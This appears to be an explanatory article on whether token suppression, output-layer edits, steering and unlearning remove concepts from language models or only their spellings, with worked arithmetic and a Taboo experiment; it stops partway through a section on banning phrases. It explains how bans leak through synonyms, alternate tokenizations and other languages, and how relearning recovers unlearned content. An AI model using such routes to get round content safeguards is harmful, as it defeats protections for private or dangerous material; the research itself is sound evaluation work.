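# Does suppressing tokens remove concepts or only their surface spellings?

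## Tokens, concepts and the places where a model can be changed

A language model builds its text out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes. Before producing each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary. In token suppression, a developer lowers the scores of chosen tokens so far that the model in effect never produces them. If a developer suppresses "violin" and a user then asks which instrument made Paganini famous, the model may well answer "the fiddle".

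A model can avoid a banned word and still give the user the answer. OpenAI's programming interface calls this setting logit bias, and its help page gives the example of a model that is discouraged from using "pot" and might finish a sentence about making soup with "saucepan" instead. OpenAI adds that a banned word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. A ban can therefore fail through another spelling or a synonym, and banning every spelling of a word would not block its synonyms. This is harmless when the subject is violins, but developers also want to keep private facts, copied text and dangerous instructions out of a model's answers. In those cases, it matters a good deal whether a method removes the content or only some ways of writing it.

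### One word on its way through a model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). The algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until it has a vocabulary. New text goes through the same merges in the same order, so the same text always produces the same "canonical" sequence of tokens. But other sequences can spell the same text. The word "cat" with its leading space can be one token, or a space followed by "cat", and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. A six-letter word like "violin" has five places where a cut can fall, which allows up to $2^5 = 32$ token sequences, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains.

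Models read text split into unusual tokens surprisingly well, given that they did not see such splits in training. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models randomly tokenized text on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. When the same models generated text, though, they went back to canonical tokens. Banning the single-token form of "violin" therefore blocks the usual way a model writes the word, but other token sequences that spell it remain available.

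The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how these parts put a divided word back together. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table", split them by hand ("ta" and "ble"), and compared the late-layer hidden state at the last piece with the one for the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, most of this reassembly happens in the very early layers. Attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece into something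 close to the vector for the whole word.

A model does not always recover a word from its tokens. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", it leads to the same continuations as the intact word, such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", it leads to "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. An earlier study, *From Tokens to Words* (2024), could not decode 23% of multi-token words from the hidden state of their last token. Still, for a large share of words, different token sequences lead to nearly the same internal representation, after which the spelling matters little.

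In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that a hidden state can hold what a word means apart from how any one language writes it. They recorded hidden states while a small multilingual model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated a noun between several pairs of languages, then averaged these vectors and inserted them while the model translated a different noun between two other languages. In their illustration, the model is translating the Estonian for "skirt" into French, receives vectors for "mill" taken from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian prompts, and writes "moulin", the French for "mill". They ran the experiment on 256 pairs of nouns with English, Russian or Chinese as the output language. For most language pairs, the inserted vectors produced the intended noun at least about as often as an ordinary request to translate it did. The evidence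 is limited to nouns, and the model could barely translate Welsh or Swahili, which its training data did not include.

Spelling comes back at the end. The output layer, also called the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this matrix $W_U$ by the last hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$, and the result is a list of raw scores, the logits:

$$z_t = W_U h_t$$

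The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For token $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "violin", "fiddle" and "cello" were the only candidates, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model then draws a token at random in these proportions, or simply takes the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts on the next one. "Fiddle" was there all along, as the runner-up.

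### Four places to intervene

The easiest place to intervene is at the logits, during generation. OpenAI's setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of each chosen token, and −100 effectively bans the token. One step earlier, a developer can alter the output layer's rows for certain tokens, which makes the change in scores part of the model itself.

Unlearning changes the weights more broadly. The developer trains the finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, the forget set, while a retain set represents what it should keep. Representation editing changes the hidden states along directions tied to a concept, either while the model runs or by editing the weights that produce those states. All four methods start from a trained model. The alternative, data filtering, leaves the material out before training begins.

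The borders between these places are less firm than the list suggests. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and found a few directions in which the final hidden states of the two differ. They then rescaled the hidden state along those directions just before the output layer:

$$z'_t = W_U (I - \alpha V V^\top) h_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the columns of $V$ are the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One can read the bracket as a change to either $h_t$ or $W_U$, since the algebra is the same. The correction varies with the hidden state, whereas a logit bias adds the same number at every step. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the correction cut the rate of unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9% without changing any stored weights. He and colleagues started from the observation that a simple linear classifier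 can often read the information needed for the right behaviour from the final hidden state, even when the logits lead to the wrong behaviour, so a model's output is a poor guide to what that state contains.

### What "removed" can mean

A developer who says they have removed the violin from a model may mean that the string "violin" does not appear in its output. Searching the output tests this if the search covers variants such as capitals and plurals. Many evaluations of unlearning use a graded version of this test, such as ROUGE, which counts how many words of a reference answer the model repeats. A model can pass both kinds of test by saying "fiddle" instead of "violin".

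Or the developer may mean that the model does not convey the content in any form. Testing that requires questions in other wordings, spellings and languages, a judge who looks at the meaning of the answers, and questions that a model can get right without writing the answer out. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, asked open-ended and multiple-choice questions about 18 subjects, from Harry Potter to cannabis. They tested several methods, including RMU, which trains a model to send its hidden states for the forget set towards a random vector. After RMU, Gemma-2-2B-it correctly answered only 7.3% of the open-ended questions but 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing gives 25%. The model could still sometimes recognise content that it had largely stopped producing.

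The most demanding claim is that nobody can recover the content from the model, even by altering it. Researchers test this with probes (small classifiers used to detect the information in hidden states) and with relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a relearning test in which researchers train the unlearned model a little more on data that does not overlap with the content, then check whether the content comes back. For comparison, they apply the same procedure to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, which ideally does not produce the content.

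When Suslik and colleagues trained their edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a few paragraphs about the erased subject, accuracy rose to between 70% and 76% for earlier methods and to 35% for their own. Some of that rise could be new learning, since the paragraphs were about the subject. The problem gets worse with stronger attacks. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, cite work by Chen and colleagues in which an attack on the model's input vectors drew out knowledge that the model had never seen. Without a retrained model for comparison, a test of this kind cannot show whether it recovered knowledge or supplied it.

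A model that passes the hardest of these tests can still fail the easier ones, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer may delete a phone number from the training data and retrain from scratch, and the new model may still produce that number, because it has learned from other data what phone numbers look like. Retraining removes the influence of particular data but doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce a particular output. Conversely, a model that doesn't output the number may still have it stored in its weights.

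Ren and colleagues organize their survey around this difference. They call a method removal-intended if it aims to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, or the trace left by training on it. A suppression-intended method only keeps the material out of the output, and the model may still encode it. The ideal result for both is the model retrained without the forget set. The task is to minimize the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$, where $p_u$ is the output distribution of the unlearned model and $p^*$ is that of the ideal model.

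The formula compares outputs, so it cannot by itself distinguish removal from suppression. Showing removal requires evidence beyond ordinary outputs. A method could in principle reduce the distance to zero without changing any weights, and Ren and colleagues count methods that change only the prompt as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the standard of comparison. They describe constraints on decoding as "external filters rather than removal of learned information". But their definition also allows the distance to be measured in behaviour alone, which has the same limitation.

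A second difficulty is that the labels classify methods by their purpose, which may differ from their effect. The main removal-intended technique is gradient ascent, which runs the usual training objective in reverse on the forget set. Ren and colleagues review evidence that it mostly suppresses. One experiment compared a model's hidden states for questions from the forget set with those for similar questions it had never seen. After unlearning, the forget-set questions formed their own cluster, far from the unseen ones. A model that had forgotten the material should represent both sets alike, so this one evidently still distinguished the questions it had been trained to fail.

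*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, adds a grade between suppression and what it calls true forgetting. In this intermediate grade, the trace in the hidden states is weaker, but partial recovery is still possible. The survey finds no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. A token ban is suppression by construction, because it changes neither the weights nor the hidden states for a given text.

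### What counts as a concept

Someone must decide what the content is before any of these tests can start, and ordinary language does little to settle it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to "forget Stephen King" would have to lose the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. It is also unclear whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than intended.

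Researchers do not agree on a definition either. Körner and colleagues define a concept as a mental representation that different languages express in different words. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines it as a discrete variable behind the text, such as tense, sentiment or topic. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from the relation between a symbol and a set of objects, so "red" and the Latin "rubrum" apply to the same objects. All three definitions allow for content that stays the same when the word changes, but an evaluator cannot work out from them which questions to ask.

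A concept can be defined operationally as what its surface forms have in common. A surface form is any particular way of writing something, such as a spelling, an inflection, a synonym, a phrasing, a script or a language. A model still has the concept if it can convey, use or recognise the content in any of these forms. To test for the concept of a violin, an evaluator would ask the model to name the instrument in German, describe it without naming it, say what Stradivari built, and pick it out of a list of four. A single clear success, above what guessing would give, shows that the model still has the concept. Failure on every question is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because there is no end to the possible forms and the evaluator has tried only some of them.

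Under this definition, the developer still has to decide how much of the content counts. "Fiddle" names the same object as "violin" but also suggests folk music. The ban in the opening example failed if the aim was to stop the model from identifying the instrument, but it worked if the aim was to keep one word out of a crossword clue.

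## What a change to output scores can and cannot do

After a ban on "violin", the model's chance of producing "fiddle" or something else depends on the probabilities it gave those alternatives before the ban. For a single word, one can calculate the new chances from those probabilities by hand.

### What happens to the next token

Let $p(t)$ be the probability of token $t$ as the next one, and $b_t$ the number that a developer adds to its logit. Microsoft, which documents the same logit-bias setting as OpenAI, specifies that the addition comes before sampling. Because $e^{z+b} = e^z e^b$, the bias multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by $e^{b_t}$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one:

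$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{b_t}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{b_u}}$$

The effect of a moderate bias depends heavily on how probable the other tokens are. A bias of −5 takes a token from 60% to 1%, but it takes a token from 99.9% only to 87%, because the other tokens started with just 0.1% between them. A bias of −100 multiplies the weight by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is enough in normal use but still isn't zero. OpenAI used to say that this value blocks a token "in most cases" and now says that it "strongly" discourages the token. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed the bias setting among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support.

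Researchers who run a model themselves can set the logit to minus infinity, which makes the ban exact. Let $B$ be the set of banned tokens and $P(B)$ their total probability before the ban. Every token outside $B$ then has the new probability

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{1 - P(B)}$$

All the survivors grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay as they were. That makes it easy to calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

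$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t \notin B} p'(t) \ln \frac{p'(t)}{p(t)} = -\ln\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr)$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same result for models that must write in a fixed format. They also show that a ban is the smallest change that removes the forbidden tokens, in the sense that no other distribution without them is as close to the original. But the formula contains only $P(B)$, so the divergence would be the same whether the remaining probability lay entirely on synonyms or entirely on falsehoods.

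Suppose a model has to continue "She played the" and assigns possible next tokens the invented probabilities in the first column below. The leading space inside the quotation marks is part of each token.

| Next token | No ban | Ban on " violin" | Ban on " violin", " Violin" and " viol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " violin" | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| " fiddle" | 10% | 25% | 30.3% |
| " instrument" | 8% | 20% | 24.2% |
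| " Violin" | 5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| " piano" | 5% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| " viol" | 2% | 5% | 0 |
| all others | 10% | 25% | 30.3% |
| divergence | 0 | 0.92 | 1.11 |

If " viol" always continues as "violin" here, four of these tokens name the right instrument. Together they have 77% of the probability before the ban, 42.5% after the narrow ban and 30.3% after the wider one. Some of the rest goes to " instrument", which is true but vague. The wider ban also triples the probability of " piano", from 5% to 15.2%, which is an error if she is a violinist. A model that always takes the most likely token, instead of drawing at random, writes "fiddle" under either ban.

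### What stays the same inside the model

A ban doesn't change any hidden state for a given text, so a probe gives the same reading with and without it. The ban affects the rest of the text only through the token the model picks instead. If the model picks " fiddle", the later hidden states are exactly those the unrestricted model would compute after writing " fiddle".

A single different token can still change what the rest of the text is about. OpenAI used to give an example in which a model had to continue "Once upon a" with both tokens for "time" banned. Instead of starting a fairy tale, the model wrote "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", which completes the first line of Poe's "The Raven".

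A fixed bias also can't adapt to its context. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) compare a single vector of biases, added at every step, with the ideal correction for a given goal, which generally depends on the preceding text. The fixed vector can match the ideal correction exactly only if that correction is the same in every context, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. This can be nearly true for a habit such as wordiness, and Cohen and colleagues did improve models' results on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks with a single vector. It is far less true for a subject such as violins. To keep a model off that subject, a developer would want "bow" to be rare in a story about an orchestra but common in one about archers, and a fixed bias on the word cannot do both. The *HeadEdit* correction of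 He and colleagues could in principle treat the two stories differently, and it needs no hand-made list of tokens.

### Spellings that escape, and words that don't deserve it

The interface takes token numbers, and a single word can have several. In *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone tried and failed to ban "assume" by entering two token numbers. Another user pointed out that the numbers came from an older model's vocabulary. In the right vocabulary, " assume", "assume" and " Assume" are each a single token, while "Assume" without the leading space is two tokens, the second of which also ends "presume". OpenAI's own soup example once banned only one token for "pot", but the current version bans two, one with a leading space and one without.

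A string can also be split in unusual ways. The upper limit on the number of splits, 32 for "violin", is $2^{n-1}$ for a string of $n$ characters, but many of these splits use pieces that aren't in the vocabulary. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count the possible splits with a diagram. Its nodes are the positions in the string, its arrows are the tokens that fit between two positions, and every path from start to end is one split. The number of paths to a position is the sum of the numbers for all positions with an arrow leading to it. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters of "violin" plus "vi", "in", "viol" and "violin". The counts, starting with 1 before the first letter, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7, so seven of the 32 splits are possible. For "Hello, world", which has twelve characters and an upper limit of 2,048, *From Language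 Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) finds 78. Longer texts have far more, and Geh and colleagues put the number for their own paper's abstract at over $10^{267}$.

The probability that a model writes a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, 2025). In most of the cases that Geh and colleagues examined, practically all of that probability came from the canonical split, which is the one the tokenizer produces. There were occasional exceptions, such as the model Gemma assigning more probability to " tongueless" as " tongue" and "less" than to its tokenizer's own split. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports a similar test, in which Qwen3-8B had to choose from lists of up to 5,000 permitted strings. It wrote the same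 tokens whether or not other splits were allowed.

These measurements come from models that were free to use the canonical split. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a softmax gives every token sequence some probability, so the other splits never have a probability of exactly zero. If a banned token had a probability of 99.9%, the ban multiplies the probability of every alternative at that step by 1,000. Synonyms get the same boost and usually start with a higher probability, so where "fiddle" fits, it will probably be more likely than an oddly split "violin". Odd splits matter more where only the word itself will do, for instance when a user asks the model to repeat it.

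If a model writes a word in unusual tokens, it must then process those tokens as part of its own text, and models do this less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split prompts into tokens at random in 27 languages. Average performance fell by 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

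A model can still write a word even if its vocabulary never had a token for it. Lesci and colleagues estimated how lacking a single token for a string from the start of training affects the string's probability. They compared strings that had just made it into the vocabulary with strings that had just missed it. In models with 850 million parameters, lacking the token made a string about 2.7 times less likely, but the models still wrote it in pieces.

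Banning the pieces causes the opposite problem. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic" in *Antislop*, a study of how to rid models of overused phrases. If the tokenizer divides the word into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first piece blocks every word that starts with the token "cat". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the game of Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a word without using certain others. One of their methods bans any token that starts with the stem of a forbidden word or is itself the start of that stem. Applied literally, this rule would extend a ban on "violin" to the tokens "vi" and "v". Candussio and colleagues note that the method sometimes blocks appropriate words.

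Any list that blocks every spelling of a word will also interfere with other words. Byte-pair vocabularies normally keep all the single bytes, so a model can always spell "violin" one letter at a time. Blocking every split therefore requires suppressing at least one of the single-letter tokens "v", "i", "o", "l" and "n", along with enough longer pieces to block the other splits. Other words need those tokens too, and Paech and colleagues found that writing quality collapsed under bans based on thousands of patterns.

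### Editing the output layer instead

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control users' settings, and so may prefer to put the ban into the weights. The obvious method, setting the output layer's row for " violin" to zero, does not guarantee that the token becomes unlikely. A logit is the product of a row and the hidden state, so a zero row gives a logit of 0, not minus infinity. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the token's probability depends on how 0 compares with the other logits.

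With the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "violin", "fiddle" and "cello", zeroing the row cuts the probability of "violin" from 86.7% to 4.2%. Subtracting 10 from all three original logits gives −5, −7 and −9 and leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but zeroing the row then raises the probability of "violin" to 99.9%.

This happened in GPT-2 small when Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary and gave them rows of random noise close to zero. Given "Dogs are great because they are" to continue, the model wrote only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". The other logits in GPT-2 small are often large and negative. GPT-2 large does not have this property, and the new words caused no trouble there.

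A different row may work better, but no row is equivalent to a ban. The logit is linear in the hidden state, so a row that gives a very low score for one hidden state gives a very high score for its opposite. At best, a row gives low scores for the hidden states that the model tends to produce. A logit bias is equivalent to adding a constant for each token in the output layer, but many models don't store such constants.

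The edit can also change how a model processes its input, because some models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. If a developer zeroes the row for " violin" in such a model, the token's input vector also becomes zero, and all the hidden states that depend on it can change. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters among the models that share the matrix. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use two separate matrices, but the smaller Llama-3.2 models share one.

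When the input and output matrices are separate, editing the output rows leaves the hidden states for a given text unchanged, just as a logit bias does. Suslik and colleagues deliberately change the hidden states by editing the input rows instead. They look for directions shared by the input vectors of related tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtract those directions from the vectors.

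### Banning a string instead of a token

If a tokenizer divides a word into several tokens, it makes more sense to ban the whole string. The natural aim is the distribution that the model would have over complete texts if one simply struck out every text containing the string. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal in this way for constraints in general: any two permitted texts keep the ratio of probabilities that they had before. The right probability for the next token $t$ after a text $x$ is then

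$$p(t \mid x, \text{no string}) \propto p(t \mid x)\,\Pr(\text{no string in the finished text} \mid x, t)$$

An ordinary mask lacks the second factor, which accounts for later tokens. It blocks only the token that would complete the banned string. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two procedures can give different results. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits at random. The rules permit 17 of the 32 possible strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0, and the model chooses 0 as its first digit half the time. The mask then forces the other four zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

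Blocking a token partway through a word can change what a sentence asserts. Suppose a tokenizer has no single token for " violin", and after "She played the" the model gives " viol" 60% and " fiddle" 40%. After " viol", it gives "in" 95% and "a" 5%. A mask that blocks "in" there leaves only "a", so the model writes "viola", a different instrument, 60% of the time. Without the mask, it would have written "viola" 3% of the time and "fiddle" 40%. Removing only the word "violin" and keeping the 3-to-40 ratio between the other two would give "viola" 7% and "fiddle" 93%.

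Reddy and colleagues derive a simple rule for the distortion. Masking divides the probability of each finished text by the product of the factors $1 - P(B)$ along its path, so it favours texts that only just avoided the ban. For "viola", 3% divided by 0.05 gives the 60%. The divergences at each step add up to an average of 1.80 in this example, against 0.84 for exact conditioning. Even a ban on a single token distorts longer texts, because it doesn't make openings that lead towards the banned word less likely.

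Generating complete texts and discarding every one that contains the string gives the exact distribution. This takes 2.3 attempts on average in the example, but far more for a long text and a long list of strings. Backtracking is a compromise. In the version by Paech and colleagues, a program checks the text after each token the model writes. When a banned string appears, the program goes back to where the string began, lowers the probability of its first token at that position, and samples again. Candussio and colleagues use a variant that waits for a complete word and compares its stem with the forbidden stems.

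Backtracking can ban "catatonic" without losing "cat", since it reacts only to the whole string. In the viola example, the model starts with " viol" 60% of the time, and the program sends it back whenever "in" follows, which results in 3% "viola" and 97% "fiddle". This is much closer to the exact answer than masking was, but "viola" is now too rare instead of too common, because every rejected "violin" becomes a "fiddle".

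Paech and colleagues also allow a soft ban, which multiplies the probability of the first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. A second rule drops any candidate with less than a tenth of the most likely token's probability, so the model still writes "Tapestry", and the program accepts it. Frequent backtracking cut the rate of text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

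This arithmetic can't predict which substitutes a real model will produce. In the first example, the tokens other than " violin" had 40% of the probability. If nearly all of that had been on " fiddle", a ban on " violin" would have left the meaning almost intact. If it had been on " piano", the ban would have made the sentence false, yet the divergence would still have been 0.92. A table of next tokens also doesn't show how the sentence will continue. In the table, " instrument" counts as a vague answer, but the model may follow it with "that Stradivari made famous", which still refers to the violin.

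## Experiments that ban words while a model is writing

In the game of Taboo, a player has to convey an idea without the words that come to mind first, so it is a natural test of what can still be conveyed when words are banned. Candussio and colleagues used 194 Italian cards from the board game, each with a target word and five words that the describer may not use. A card for "violin" might ban "bow", "strings", "orchestra", "music" and "instrument". A model had to describe the target in at most 30 words, and a guesser who saw only the description tried to name it.

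### Taboo under four kinds of ban

The study used two models with public weights: Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has four billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can reason in writing before it answers. For comparison, each model also described every target without being told that any words were forbidden.

The mildest ban was an instruction in the prompt to avoid the forbidden words and any words with the same root. The second method was a fixed list of banned tokens, which held 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens on average. But the card for the exclamation "accipicchia" forbids "per la miseria", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens for the stems "per" and "la" alone, including common prepositions and articles. The third method was backtracking, which sends the model back only after it has completed a forbidden word.

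The last method, which the researchers tried only on Gemma, changed the hidden states instead of the output scores. It relied on a sparse autoencoder, a trained decomposition of hidden states into some 65,000 directions, or features, that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, the researchers ran Gemma on the Italian for "The forbidden word is ..." and noted which feature responded most strongly to the word at layer 29 of 34. While Gemma wrote its description, they added a correction to the hidden state $h$ at that layer:

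$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d$$

Here $d$ is the average direction of the features for all the forbidden words on the card, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which must be negative to push the state away from those words. The steered model's prompt did not list the forbidden words.

The results for Gemma's descriptions were:

| Condition | Compliant | Forbidden word used verbatim | Target in Gemma's top ten guesses | Target in gpt-oss's top ten guesses |
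|---|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| instruction | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| fixed token list | 98.5% | 0 | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| backtracking | 96.4% | 0 | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

A compliant description contains no forbidden word, no related form of one, and not the target itself. Under the token list and under backtracking, every noncompliant description contained the target, which neither method banned. The last two columns come from using models as guessers. A judge model was given the description, and the researchers checked whether the target's first token was among the ten next tokens to which the judge assigned the highest probability.

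How well an instruction works depends on the model. With reasoning, gpt-oss followed it on 97.4% of the cards, and without reasoning on 72.2%. It also depends on the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. If the model had given the answer a probability below 20% without the instruction, the forbidden word still appeared in 5% of samples. If the probability had been 80% or more, it appeared in 44%. A logistic curve fits the average trend:

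$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of the word before the instruction. A word with a $P_0$ of 50% would get through about 17% of the time, although individual questions scatter widely around the curve. Naming a word can even make it likelier. Among the questions with a $P_0$ below 20%, there were 62 on which the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and on these the instruction had raised the word's probability by 41 percentage points on average.

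A token ban would eliminate all these violations, but the model would then have to write something else. If a question has a one-word answer, there may be no suitable alternative, whereas in Taboo the model has 30 words to work around the ban.

### How much of the idea got through

The token-level bans reduced Gemma's ability to get the target across but far from eliminated it. Out of 194 cards, the Gemma judge had the target among its top ten guesses for 48 when the descriptions were unrestricted and for 33 when they were written with backtracking. With gpt-oss as the judge, the numbers were 18 and 17. Chance can move the Gemma judge's rates by five or six percentage points in either direction, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

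Candussio and colleagues suggest that a token ban pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, whereas an instruction makes it overcautious. They describe steering as "preserving conceptual associations at the cost of surface compliance". They think the steered model still has the ideas behind the forbidden words and can use them to describe the target.

The figures for steering could also simply mean that the steering often failed. Almost a third of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word verbatim, and another 11.9% contained only a related form. Such words make guessing easier, as "orchestra" does for "violin". The published results don't give separate guess rates for the compliant descriptions, so we can't conclude from the 21.1% that the concepts survived when steering worked. The ranking also depends on the judge, since gpt-oss did worse on the steered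 descriptions than on those written under a token-level ban. Candussio and colleagues also point out that a feature that responds strongly to a word may have little influence on whether the model writes it.

Even the 55.7% may be too favorable, because the program that looked for violations used Italian stems and dictionary forms and would probably miss a forbidden word in translation. In the part of the study with human guessers, 44.8% of the steered descriptions switched into another language, usually English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.3% of the descriptions written under a token-level ban and none of the prompted ones.

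The judges' scores are a crude measure of what a description conveys. Neither judge ever ranked the target's first token first, either for Gemma's descriptions, with or without a ban, or for descriptions by people. Yet other people guessed the target from 85% of the descriptions that people had written carefully, and from 95% of those that people had spoken spontaneously and could add to as the game went on. The Gemma judge had the target in its top ten for only 25.0% of the written descriptions and 10.3% of the spoken ones. One likely reason is that a sensible answer can start with a different token, such as an article or a capitalised form. The scores can also be too high, because a first token like "vi" begins many words besides "violino".

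A top-ten rate can still be useful for comparing conditions if the errors are similar in each, but the ranking changes with the choice of statistic. The Gemma judge gave the target's first token the highest average probability, 0.07%, for the prompted descriptions and 0.01% for those written with backtracking, the reverse of the order in the table. A few descriptions with unusually high probabilities dominate these averages.

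The human guessers provide better evidence. Eight people read descriptions by both models and named the target for 24 of the 63 written under a token-level ban (38.1%), 9 of the 29 steered ones (31.0%) and 15 of the 64 prompted ones (23.4%). The token ban also had an advantage over an instruction in the Gemma judge's results, but the difference among the human guessers could be chance. There is no figure for people guessing from unrestricted descriptions, so this part of the study doesn't show how much a ban lowers their accuracy.

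Leaks, in which the model writes the target word itself, further complicate the comparison. Without reasoning, gpt-oss leaked the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under either token-level ban, compared with 3.1% under the instruction and 12.9% with no restriction. For these descriptions, the Gemma judge's top-ten rate rose from 17.5% without a ban to 24.7% with backtracking. This rise is more likely to have come from the model using the target word when related words were banned than from the ban making its descriptions clearer.

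The design of the game also limits what the experiment can show about concepts, because it banned words related to the target but never the target itself. If Gemma gets "violin" across without "bow" or "orchestra", then the idea of a violin doesn't depend on those words. But this shows little about whether Gemma also conveyed the idea of a bow, since "small, wooden, held under the chin" describes a violin without mentioning a bow. An experimenter could test the banned concepts themselves by asking the guessers which forbidden words the description brought to mind, or by banning every form of the target and seeing whether people still guessed it.

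A token ban doesn't alter the hidden states for a given text, so the experiment can measure only how much of the content still reaches a reader. The models' small size complicates this measurement, because many of the descriptions were poor for reasons that may be unrelated to a ban. The researchers judged 25 of 160 descriptions in the human study inappropriate. For "semolino" (semolina), the steered Gemma described a pimple, and Gemma under a token-level ban described a salty drop of liquid such as a tear.

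Larger models play Taboo better, but *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024) reports that quality improves only slowly with size and that even smaller models can follow the game's format. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) scored human play at 80.5 out of 100 for Taboo and 86.9 on average over four word and drawing games, where OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 82.2. Candussio and colleagues also gave ten cards to larger models. The Gemma judge ranked the target in its top ten for 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions, the same share as for people's descriptions of those cards. The larger models were tested only in their chat versions, and were instructed to avoid the forbidden words rather than having tokens banned. With a token ban, they would probably convey more of the target than Gemma did, so the results for Gemma are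 likely to understate how much can get past a ban.

### Banning thousands of phrases

Paech and colleagues banned up to 8,000 overused patterns at once. One was the name "Elara", which was about 85,000 times as common in stories by Gemma-3-12B as in human text. They generated 1,000 stories for each method and ban-list length, and had GPT-5 score the writing out of 100. The unrestricted model scored 67.8.

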